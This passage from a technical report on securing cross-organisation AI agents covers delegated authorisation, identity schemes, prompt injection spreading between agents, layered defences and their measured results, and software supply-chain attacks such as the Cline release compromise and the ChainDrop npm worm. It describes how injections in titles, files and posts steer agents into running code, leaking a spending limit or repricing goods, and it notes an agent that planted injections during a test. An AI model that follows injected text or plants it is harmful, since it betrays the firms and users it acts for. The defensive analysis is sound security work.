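A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Lotfi and colleagues therefore also recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the holder of a particular cryptographic key. These would have helped in the Drift case only if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

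A firm may have to build much of this itself. AGNTCY published a sample token with similar fields, in which an employee's authority to restart one named service passes through two agents, but AGNTCY's software does not issue such tokens yet.

### Passing on less authority than one holds

Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. An agent may pass on only authority it holds, so the supplier's agent can't be allowed any action that the purchasing agent isn't, and the subcontractor's agent can't be allowed any action that the supplier's agent isn't. Spending limits can't rise along the chain, and expiry times can't move later. As long as the calendar enforces the token's limits, someone who takes over the subcontractor's agent can use the token only to book one delivery on Thursday morning.

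*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to everything passed on with a task. An agent working for another may use only the permissions they share. If the calling agent may order and book, and the agent it calls may book and invoice, the second agent may book for the first but not order or invoice. Restrictions accumulate, so if the caller needs human approval for an order, every agent it calls needs it too. The paper's software intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy, and agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks. It was designed for a company's own platform, where one system can evaluate every call. Between companies, the authorisation server may have to compare permissions that two firms have worded differently, so partners need to agree the wording beforehand.

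Checking each handover separately does not limit total spending. If the purchasing agent splits the job between two helper agents and gives each a limit of $20,000, neither has more authority than the purchasing agent, but together they can spend $40,000. The ordering system therefore has to count both agents' spending against one running total. Delegation chains also need a maximum length, and cancelling a token should cancel every token derived from it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *InterSAGE*, a proposed set of protocols for trust between agents, that chains without these two safeguards can be used to launder authority.

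### What MCP and A2A require

Both standards changed in 2026, and some published criticism of them no longer applies. A2A reached version 1.0 in March and 1.0.1 in May, and the current MCP specification dates from 28 July.

| | MCP, July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the caller's authority | Optional | Required for every operation, under rules the operator sets |
| Tokens limited to one audience | Required where authorisation is in use | Left open |
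| Token lifetime | Short lifetimes recommended | Left open |
| Name of the requested action | In every tool call | No standard field |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional but sets firm rules for servers that adopt it. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service must obtain a separate token and must not pass on the one it received. Without these rules, a token for the delivery calendar might also open the ordering system. The specification leaves the workings of the authorisation server to its operator, so a company should ask a partner how long its tokens last.

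In A2A, an agent's operator writes the list of skills on its agent card. The operator can sign the card, and a client that checks the signature will detect any change to the address or description. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A signature also doesn't prove that the agent has the listed skills. A supplier could list "certified server installation" on a correctly signed card without holding any certificate. In August 2026 Lotfi and colleagues criticised A2A for leaving these claims unverified, and the criticism still applies to the current version.

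They also wrote that once a task has passed through several agents, an A2A agent can identify only its immediate caller. This is still true of the standard, because none of the fields AGNTCY lists for a task or message identifies the original principal. The data company Eon ran into this gap. Two of their other criticisms are too broad for the current specifications. They describe A2A's security controls as optional guidance, but version 1.0 requires an authority check on every operation. They also say that agent protocols treat audience limits as optional, but MCP requires them wherever authorisation is used.

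Since version 1.0 of A2A, agents have been able to pause a task and ask for more authority. If the subcontractor's agent finds that only Friday slots are left, it can pause and send a request through the supplier's agent and the purchasing agent, which also pause, to the buyer. The specification does not define what the buyer's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, but it rules out treating the pause itself as permission or assuming that one approval covers later messages. Ghumare adds that the resulting credential should go directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in the chain could read it if it were passed back through them.

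An MCP server receives the name of a tool, such as "book_delivery", so a simple rule can allow or refuse the call. An A2A agent usually has to work out what the caller wants from ordinary text, which makes such a rule harder to apply. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller would declare the action in a fixed field. This declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions. No such extension exists yet, so for now a rule is most reliable when applied to the tool call that follows the request.

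### Comparing the identity schemes

OAuth lets a person authorise an application to act for them, so its extensions are best at showing whose authority an agent carries. They are weaker between companies, because somebody normally has to register each agent with each partner and exchange a secret. A draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents replaces this step with a web address where the agent's operator publishes its keys for the partner to fetch. MCP already recommends this method. The method shows that the caller controls a particular domain, but not which model is running there.

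Workload certificates give a running program a short-lived cryptographic identity. They help a company tell its own services apart, and partners can check them if they trust the issuer. They don't name the person who requested the work. AGNTCY's signed "badge" adds a description of the agent and its publisher, and AGNTCY's software lets administrators allow or refuse individual tools.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) adds a check on the agent's software. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners, so they need no common authority. An agent's token can record its approved model, its tools and a fingerprint of its system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator. With each request, the computer that runs the agent sends a signed report of what is running now, which the receiver compares with the token.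 A supplier could then notice that the manufacturer's agent had changed overnight.

InterSAGE uses an identity card with separately signed parts for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who takes over the operator's servers therefore can't pass the agent off as another developer's product. Skill distributors and tool providers sign credentials for what the agent can do, which would replace the self-written list of capabilities on an A2A card. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a design and leave performance tests to later papers.

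| Scheme | Which software | Who operates it | For whom it acts | What it may do now | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with Token Exchange | The registered application | Through registration or a web domain | Yes, with the chain of agents | Scope as it stood when the token was issued | Established standards |
| Workload certificates | One running program | Through the certificate's issuer | No | No | Established standards |
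| AGNTCY badge and tool rules | The publisher's description | Through the badge's issuer | Not in the badge | Tool rules, checked at each call | Available; no tokens for single tasks |
| ATI | Model, tools and system prompt | Yes | Only the organisation where the request began | Three fixed rules, checked at each tool call | Open-source code, tested in a simulation |
| InterSAGE | Developer and code package | Yes | Through a delegation chain | Signed maximum plus local rules | Design |

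A firm that connects agents now can combine OAuth tokens with workload certificates, since they serve different purposes. It will also encounter other proposals. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) builds on certificates, while *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) covers delegation and how revocations spread between organisations. Both are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one, so a vendor's support for such a draft does not amount to compliance with a standard.

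### How well Agent Trust Infrastructure did in a test

Nguyen and Husain measured how many attacks their design stopped, and found no comparable figures for the other open-source tools they examined. They simulated eight organisations with university-style offices. Each had five agents, for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contacts. The attacks involved only two of the organisations.

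The researchers tested 14 kinds of attack on five models. They worded each attack in five ways and ran every version three times on each model, which gave 75 attempts per attack, minus a few that failed for technical reasons. Five judge models voted on whether each attack had failed. Four of the judges were also among the models under test, though the panel was unanimous in 86% of cases.

With no protection, 43% of attacks failed, often because the model refused to cooperate. The researchers then added protections one at a time. Checking the agent's key raised the share of failed attacks to 49%, and checking its certificate raised it to 61%. Comparing the model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions raised it to 76%, and rules on individual tool calls raised it to 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the protections (92%) as without them (91%). The checks took less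 than 0.2 milliseconds per request.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an approval that has already been used | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Notes contain a hidden instruction to the agent | 51% | 52% |
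| An agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

These results are more useful than the 84% average. A check that matches an attack exactly, such as refusing an expired certificate, works whatever the model does. The rule against changing another organisation's records applies to only one kind of tool call, so it stopped fewer attacks. Hidden instructions got through about as often as before. ATI would therefore give almost no benefit to an organisation that mainly faces hidden instructions, but would help one with many forged logins a lot. The average also includes three attacks for which the researchers filled in some values by reasoning. Across the other 11, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

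Two of the five models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it 93% of the time. All five, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by November 2026, so current models might resist more or fewer attacks unaided.

The test is weaker evidence about real deployments because the whole simulation ran as one program. When a request passed between organisations, the software checked only the rules on tool calls and whether the partner was still trusted. The test can't show how separate companies would cope with a late revocation notice, a stolen signing key or a partner that issues certificates carelessly. The researchers tested cutting off a whole partner but not an individual agent. Their attackers also used prepared wordings, whereas a real attacker can try something else after a refusal.

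Comparing models and prompts has a further weakness. It relies on an honest report from the computer that runs the agent, and an intruder who controls that computer can falsify the report. Some processors can produce evidence that is harder to forge. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys these processors but still lists verifying a whole chain of agents as one of the open problems.

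### When the spending limit changes during a negotiation

In the purchasing example from Reid and colleagues, the agent checks its limit only at the start, so it misses a later cut from $20,000 to $10,000. Suppose the buyer makes this cut at 14:00 on Wednesday, when the agent is about to accept a price of $16,000. The manufacturer could stop the deal in three ways.

| Method | How long the old limit can last | Main cost | What happens when it fails |
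|---|---|---|---|
| Check the limit at commitment | The moment between the check and the acceptance | One lookup per order | Orders wait, or go out unchecked |
| Issue tokens that last 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes | Constant renewals | Agents stop as their tokens run out |
| Push a revocation notice | Seconds, if the notice arrives | An up-to-date list of every system that relies on the limit | The old limit stays in force and nobody notices |

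Checking the agent's limit when it commits to a purchase would stop the $16,000 deal even at 14:01. The ordering software has to run this check, because a model may not follow an instruction to check its limit. The check also has to happen before the agent sends anything the supplier could treat as an acceptance. The firm must decide in advance what happens when the system that stores the limits is down. For a large order, waiting for the system to come back usually costs less than making a mistaken purchase.

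With 15-minute tokens, a deal at 14:10 could still go through. Renewing them throughout a three-day negotiation takes 288 requests per agent, which is little work for a computer. The more likely mistake is that the authorisation server copies the old scope into each new token without looking up the current limit, so the agent keeps its $20,000 limit indefinitely.

Pushed revocation depends on knowing where the old authority is in use. Drift's customers had difficulty working this out for their API keys. An extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) helps with staff access because, according to the MCP project, it lets a company manage that access to MCP servers centrally, through its staff login system. A supplier's or subcontractor's system may not be on any central list of places where the company's authority is in use.

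For purchases, the check at commitment should take priority, because an order is hard to undo after that point. Short-lived tokens are more useful for an agent that reads customer records, since every request may do harm. Pushed revocation is most valuable in an emergency, such as a stolen credential. The methods can be used together, so that a token's expiry limits the damage if a revocation notice is lost.

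The supplier can strengthen the check at commitment by requiring a signed confirmation from the manufacturer's ordering system. The system sends it once the order has passed, and it covers that order alone, such as order 4417 at $9,600, valid for five minutes. If the two firms agree that nothing else counts as an acceptance, the supplier doesn't have to rely on the agent's word or see the spending limit. The manufacturer can test the arrangement by starting a trial purchase, lowering the limit halfway through and checking whether the order still goes out.

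### What a valid authorisation leaves open

Even if the supplier has verified the agent, every signature is valid and the price is below the limit, the agent can still spend $9,600 on servers that don't fit the manufacturer's racks. The ordering system can compare an order with a list of permitted actions, but it can't tell whether the order makes sense. AGNTCY acknowledges the same limit in its own design. A person who approves a request can consider the original objective, but the systems further down the chain can't check an action against an objective written in ordinary prose.

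The checks would also pass if a hidden line in the supplier's quotation had steered the agent towards those servers, but the lower spending limit would have kept the loss below $10,000.

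## Handling content from other organisations' agents

A signature on a supplier's quotation shows who sent it, but the wording can still change what the purchasing agent does. Even an honest supplier's sales agent could have copied that wording from a web page or a customer's email that an attacker wrote. An organisation whose agents read outside material needs defences that deal with the content itself, and limits on the damage if those defences fail.

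### Why models follow text they are only meant to read

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer's name in a database, it can send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model gets the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one text. Developers add markers to show where each part begins and train models to give the operator's part priority. Trained models strongly tend to do this, but nothing enforces it, and unfamiliar wording can defeat the training. An attacker can put that wording in anything an agent reads, even the title of a bug report, as happened at Cline.

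Business messages make this harder because they are full of legitimate requests. A purchasing agent should answer when a supplier asks it to confirm the delivery address. A question about the buyer's budget has the same form, and the agent must understand the buyer's interests to know that it should not answer.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent is negotiating to buy a server. Its instructions include the $10,000 limit, and the supplier has quoted $9,200. The supplier's agent then describes two configurations and asks for the approved budget, so that it can recommend the better fit. The software adds this message to the model's text, which already contains the limit. Answering seems to help with the task, so the model writes a reply that discloses the limit. The software sends the reply because the agent has permission to write to suppliers, and the supplier's agent recommends the configuration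 that costs $9,900.

Nobody hid anything in that message, and the agent broke no access rule. An instruction to keep the limit secret would usually help, but it relies on the same tendency that failed here. Keeping the number out of the model's text is safer. The ordering system already checks the limit when the agent commits to a purchase, so the buyer can give the agent a target price and leave the limit in the ordering system.

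Better training has reduced the problem of prompt injection but not removed it. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### How an instruction spreads between agents

Once an agent has followed an injected instruction, its output can pass the instruction on to other agents. In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described an "AI worm", an injection that also makes an email assistant copy it into outgoing messages, so that it reaches other people's assistants. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) applied the idea to agents that work together inside one system, testing it on a row of agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the planted text, and the others worked on its output. When each agent saw only part of the earlier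 messages, an instruction that copied itself could reach every agent in the row, while one without this ability often failed to get past the second agent.

In a second simulation, 50 agents chatted in random pairs, and the instruction reached all of them in about 11 rounds. But it died out quickly unless the researchers worded it so that the agents' memory system would rate it as important.

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, is closer to the situation between organisations because its assistants had no contact with each other. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory and asked it to read and write files, which people then exchanged. The researchers placed one poisoned file in each of 36 simulated workplaces and households. An assistant that read the file stored the instruction in its memory and later wrote it into an unrelated document, which somebody else's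 assistant then read. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports these results:

| Model behind the assistants | Assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Runs in which the chain reached a fourth assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 76% |

The set-up favoured the attacker. Every assistant in a run used the same model, and the researchers tuned the instruction to that model, whereas people who exchange files in practice use a mixture of models. The assistants' software did not screen what went into memory. The attack also used an outside web service to put a fresh copy of the instruction into each new file, so a firm that blocked unknown addresses would have stopped that version. Still, in a larger simulation, one infected file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps, so clearing an assistant's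 memory does little good while such files remain in circulation.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, got much less worrying results. They gave one agent in a team of six a belief to spread by messaging the others as they worked on a coding project. A belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The two studies' results probably differ because a harmful ideology stands out in a coding project, while an instruction about how to save documents looks like part of the job. The warning may therefore not work against poisoned files.

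OpenAI found self-copying injections while training its own models and disclosed them on 25 September 2026. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the simplest was a passage hidden in an email, which asked for replies in Spanish with the whole email quoted underneath. The agent did as asked, so its reply also contained the passage. OpenAI had seen no case outside training.

Injections can also spread between agents that never exchange a message or a file. Reid and colleagues describe an agent adding a tool to a public registry, where other firms' agents later find and use it. Even an organisation that vets its own agents carefully can pick up an injected instruction this way. Agents can also plant injections themselves, as one did during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

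### What researchers counted on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents, provides rare evidence of injections outside the laboratory. For *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the network's first 72 hours (28 to 31 January). They found that 506 of the posts (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at any agent that read them.

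The 506 posts were attempts, and Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many agents complied, so the figure does not show how often the attempts succeeded. One account wrote 60 of the posts, of which 59 were duplicates asking readers to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. Riegler later said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the agents behind the most prolific manipulation to behave that way.

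Later counts used wider definitions. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of posts and comments for typical attack wording and flagged about 4%. Most of the flagged items contained commands for the site's programming interface or tried persuasion, and only 3.7% were prompt injection in the narrow sense. Of the replies to attack posts, 4.9% were compliant and 7.5% warned others or reported the post. A compliant reply does not prove that the agent carried out the request. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a 17-day study by the security firm 10a Labs, classified 1.48% of 228,684 posts as malicious. The studies counted different things, so the percentages do not show a trend.

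A live experiment showed that posts could make agents act. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the security company's researchers published posts with a harmless link and recorded who opened it. In less than a week they logged visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored them. Opening a link is also a small request for an agent that already browses the web, so the result does not show that the same agents would have handed over a password.

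The researchers first tried their posts on their own test agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored posts that looked like ordinary injections, so the researchers rewrote the posts until they found a style that worked. A firm that tests its agents only with well-known attack phrases will overestimate how secure they are.

### Defences along the path of a message

A supplier's quotation passes through several stages between arrival and payment. A firm can add a defence at each stage, but no single defence is enough.

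The manufacturer should first treat all incoming text as untrusted, even when it comes from a partner whose identity it has verified. Its software can label the quotation as outside material, and a filter can look for passages that read like commands. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) recommends message formats that keep instructions separate from content, enforced where messages enter. These measures stop crude injections and have few drawbacks apart from some false alarms. However, if the filter misses an unusual wording, the model may follow the text despite the label.

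The next defence is to have the quotation read by a component without permissions, such as a second model with no tools, passwords or access to the buyer's instructions. If the quotation contains an injection, this model has no tools to misuse and no secrets to reveal. The manufacturer pays for an extra model call, and the second model sometimes misinterprets a document because it lacks the background. The protection is lost if the second model writes a free-text summary for the purchasing agent, because the summary can repeat the injected instruction.

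For that reason, only fixed fields should go any further. The reader might return a product code from a known list, a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and ordinary software would reject anything else. These fields have no room for an instruction or for a useful remark such as "we are discontinuing this model in March", so somebody has to look at the messages that don't fit the form. A reader compromised by an injected instruction can also fill in the fields with correctly formatted but false values. Developers tend to undo the protection over time by adding a free-text "comments" field.

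Tracking where data came from helps protect against false values. The software labels each value with its source, and a rule limits how the agent may use it. For example, the purchasing system could pay only into bank accounts whose numbers came from the supplier register, and refuse any that came from an email. This also prevents a supplier's statement that "the finance director has approved this" from counting as approval. Every tool has to preserve the labels, which makes this expensive to add to existing systems. When a model combines ten sources in one paragraph, the software cannot tell which part came from which source. If it then labels the whole paragraph as untrusted, the agent may be unable to do much with it. Signed messages between agents have a related weakness, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction will still sign its harmful message correctly.

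Checks on outgoing content catch some of what gets through. Software can hold back a reply that contains the price limit or a password, and can block connections to addresses that are not on an approved list. The list needs upkeep, and staff will complain when it blocks a new partner. It also won't stop a leak to an approved supplier. A filter that looks for "$10,000" will miss a paraphrase such as "we could stretch to just under five figures". A similar check can screen what an assistant writes to its memory. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack, though it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

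Finally, a person approves actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier. This can stop an attack that has got past every other defence. Approval takes time, and it works only if there are few enough requests for someone to read them properly. If the agent writes the summary on the approval screen, an injection can shape that summary too, so the screen should show the payee, the amount and the source of the bank details as the software recorded them.

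### How well the defences did in tests

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured several of these defences in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, using 14 kinds of attack with 50 versions of each. The agents already had instructions to refuse unauthorised requests, but attacks could still make four of the six act outside their role. The table gives the success rates of the two kinds of attack that matter most here.

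| Defence | Injection through documents and tools | Injection through another agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model only | 43% | 31% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 43% | 2.8% |
| Filters at every agent | 9.5% | 31% |
| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | 38% | 24% |
| All four together | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Limiting each agent's tools did little to reduce injections, but it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside the agent's role. The filters wrongly flagged 2.3% of content, and the four defences together made the system 4.7% slower. Paul and Nandy did not report how many legitimate tasks failed as a result, which a firm would need to know before buying such a system.

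The overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rates for the separate categories average 3.2%, so the overall figure is approximate. The filters made no difference to messages between agents, which is odd because they examined those messages too. A bigger limitation is that the models dated from 2024 and the final set of attacks was fixed. The paper cites a review of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85% of the time.

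Training has quickly made models better at resisting injections. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to invent injections and then used to train its other models. In a test on the older GPT-5.1, with injections placed in outside material, this attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against it, failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. A direct injection comes through the user's own input, while an indirect one comes through a document or other outside source. Injections from other organisations' agents are indirect, and models are worse at resisting these. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections in OpenAI's tests but 97.13% of indirect ones.

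OpenAI found no loss of general ability from this training and no rise in needless refusals. The company ran these tests itself, and some used an attacker the model had faced in training, so a different attacker might do better.

Designs that separate reading from acting give up some usefulness for a firmer guarantee against prompt injection. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested one called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any outside text. A second model, without tools, reads the outside text and supplies values for the program, while ordinary software tracks where each value came from. Injected text therefore can't add a step to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with this guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

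The guarantee does not cover false values, so a dishonest quotation could still mislead the program. The design suits tasks with predictable steps, such as paying an invoice. The steps in a negotiation depend on what the other side writes, so the manufacturer would probably need a weaker arrangement there.

### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate is less comforting when an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

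$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The attacker therefore has about a 95% chance of at least one success. At the 2.87% failure rate reported for GPT-6 Sol, about 103 attempts would give the same chance. Even a 0.1% failure rate would give the attacker a 26% chance over 300 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Resending the same text adds less than the formula suggests, because an agent that has ignored a post once will probably ignore most duplicates. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula suggests. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna in *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 development runs before it spread reliably. The researchers stopped attacking another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. They warn against reading this as immunity, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage.

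An attacker can also practise away from the target agent. OpenAI let its attack model practise on a simulated copy of an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The model then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A victim might have seen no failed attempts beforehand, so their absence from the logs is weak evidence of safety.

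An injection that works on one agent will probably also work on every other agent with the same model and instructions. If the manufacturer runs 50 purchasing agents, each with a daily limit of $500, one injection could cost it $25,000 in a day. A shared daily limit of $5,000 would cap the loss at that amount, whatever the injection said. Limiting access to data also reduces the damage. An agent that can open only one customer's record for each enquiry can leak much less than one that can export the whole database.

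The firm can also make it harder for attackers to learn what gets past its filter. It can suspend a counterparty's access after a few suspicious messages, and it can avoid telling the sender which phrase triggered the filter. Neither step helps against an attacker who has practised on a copy of the system, so the limits on spending and data should come first.

### Keeping one counterparty's information from another

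An agent can reveal information without being attacked, because it has access to that information when it writes a reply. On Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys and 6,128 references to agents' system prompts or configuration files. Some of the keys may have been fake, and one account produced over 8,000 of the scan's roughly 25,000 matches, possibly because somebody was using it to try to elicit secrets.

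For a purchasing department, the more likely leak is from one supplier to another. If the manufacturer's agent negotiates with two suppliers in the same context, the model's input includes the first supplier's price when it writes to the second. The agent might quote that price to bargain, even though the first supplier gave it in confidence.

The remedy is a separate context for each counterparty, with its own memory and files. Ordinary software, or a model that cannot send messages, then compares the final offers. The manufacturer loses some bargaining power, because its agent can no longer tell one supplier that another is cheaper. A buyer can restore some of it by approving a specific statement, such as "we have a lower offer", for use in the second negotiation. The separation fails if the contexts share a memory file or a search tool that indexes every conversation. To check, the firm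 can put a made-up price into one negotiation and see whether the agent in the other can find it.

Customer data needs a different measure, because the agent often has to mention a customer without needing to know who the customer is. Suppose the manufacturer's agent is arranging a repair with an outside workshop. Before the case reaches the model, software replaces the customer's name, phone number and address with placeholders such as "Customer 17" and keeps the real details in a store that the model can't read. The model uses the placeholders when it writes to the workshop. If the workshop needs the address to collect the machine, the software fills it in as the message leaves.

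Placeholders also limit the damage from an injection. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, at least 96% of the infected assistants sent files to the attacker's service, and files with placeholders would have been far less useful to the attacker. But the model can't detect a misspelt name or an impossible address when a placeholder hides it. The remaining details may also identify the customer, since a town and an unusual machine can be enough. The software that fills in the real details also needs a rule about who may receive which ones. Otherwise an injected agent could address a message about Customer 17 to a stranger, and the software would add the customer's phone number.

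## Protecting software dependencies and release pipelines

Outside software is more dangerous than outside text because a computer can run malicious code without a model first being deceived by it. The manufacturer's developers wrote only part of its ordering system. The rest consists of components written by people the manufacturer doesn't know, and anyone who tampers with those components can reach the orders without sending the purchasing agent a message.

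### How software reaches its users

Developers share reusable code as packages, which they publish in public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index (PyPI). The packages a program needs to work are its dependencies. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own, so installing one can bring in hundreds. A package may include an install script, which runs automatically during installation with the same access to files and passwords as the person or agent installing the package.

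A project's maintainer needs a publishing credential, usually an access token from the registry, to publish a new version. Many projects use a release pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and publishes the software on a temporary computer provided by a service such as GitHub Actions. The pipeline may keep files from earlier runs in a build cache and reuse them to save time.

Agents affect the security of dependencies and releases in three ways. Coding agents choose and install packages. They also hold credentials that attackers want, such as the database and code repository keys in their settings. Some projects use agents to sort bug reports, review code or prepare releases. An agent can endanger a release even if it has no permission to publish one, as happened with Cline in February 2026.

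### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent on GitHub to sort new bug reports. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude and could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how this setup put all of Cline's users at risk.

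The title of each report went straight into the agent's instructions, so a prompt injection in the title could make the agent run an attacker's program. That program could do little directly, because the agent had no permission to change Cline's code. But the agent shared a build cache with the pipeline that published a test version of Cline every night. The attacker's program could replace files in the cache, which the nightly pipeline would then load and run with access to its publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish the regular version, because the registries tied them to the publisher or the package and did not distinguish between test and regular versions.

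Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. On 9 February, after 39 days without a proper reply, he published it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace their credentials. But they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page they checked showed no active tokens because it did not list that one. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

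At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the forgotten token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version matched the previous one except for an install script that put OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, a figure that neither Khan nor Cline gives. Download counts include automated systems and repeat installations, so fewer people were probably affected.

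Some summaries, including one by Willison (2026), attribute the release to exploitation of the flaw that Khan found. This is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is stronger for some of its steps than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A report's title could make the agent run a stranger's program | Khan did this in a copy of the project, and it worked in every attempt |
| The program could reach the publishing credentials through the cache | Khan worked this out from the project's settings, having used the technique elsewhere; Cline later described the same route |
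| Somebody tampered with the cache before 9 February | Nightly builds failed between 31 January and 3 February with traces typical of a testing tool that Khan had published; nobody has identified who did it |
| The intruder had a valid npm token | Certain, since it published version 2.3.0 |
| The intruder got the token through the bug-report agent | Khan writes only that the intruder "presumably" exploited the same issue |

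It is also unknown whether the intruder was the person who had emailed Khan, or why they chose OpenClaw. Cline called the change benign because OpenClaw is legitimate software. But companies whose developers downloaded the changed version received an agent that nobody had vetted and whose access nobody had limited. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

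### Worms that republish themselves

Whoever published Cline 2.3.0 used one stolen credential on one package. The Shai-Hulud worms are programs that use stolen publishing credentials to copy themselves from victim to victim. When someone installs an infected package, its install script searches the computer for tokens. If it finds an npm token, it looks up the packages that the token can publish, adds itself to them and releases new versions. Those versions infect the next people to install them, without further work by the attacker. The packages still work normally, so users have little reason to suspect anything.

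The first of these worms appeared in September 2025 and copied itself into the 20 most popular packages that a stolen token could reach (Krebs on Security, 2025). ChainDrop, a later variant, tries every package the compromised account can publish. On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* counted 11 packages infected at the start and 433 more infected through them. The spread took less than four hours, according to StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects release pipelines. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, lists packages associated with Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik among those affected.

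The figure of two billion installs reflects the packages' normal popularity, and most of those installs did not involve the infected versions. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the worm run in ten environments and found 453 public code repositories, across five accounts, that matched its method of storing stolen data. These are minimum figures because a security company sees only part of the internet.

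The worms have also started targeting AI tools. Aikido, another security company, reported that a compromised release of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager, stole credentials for AI coding tools and spread through its victims' packages. By September, Shai-Hulud searched 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). A developer who has connected a coding agent to a database and a code store may have stored the credentials for both in one file.

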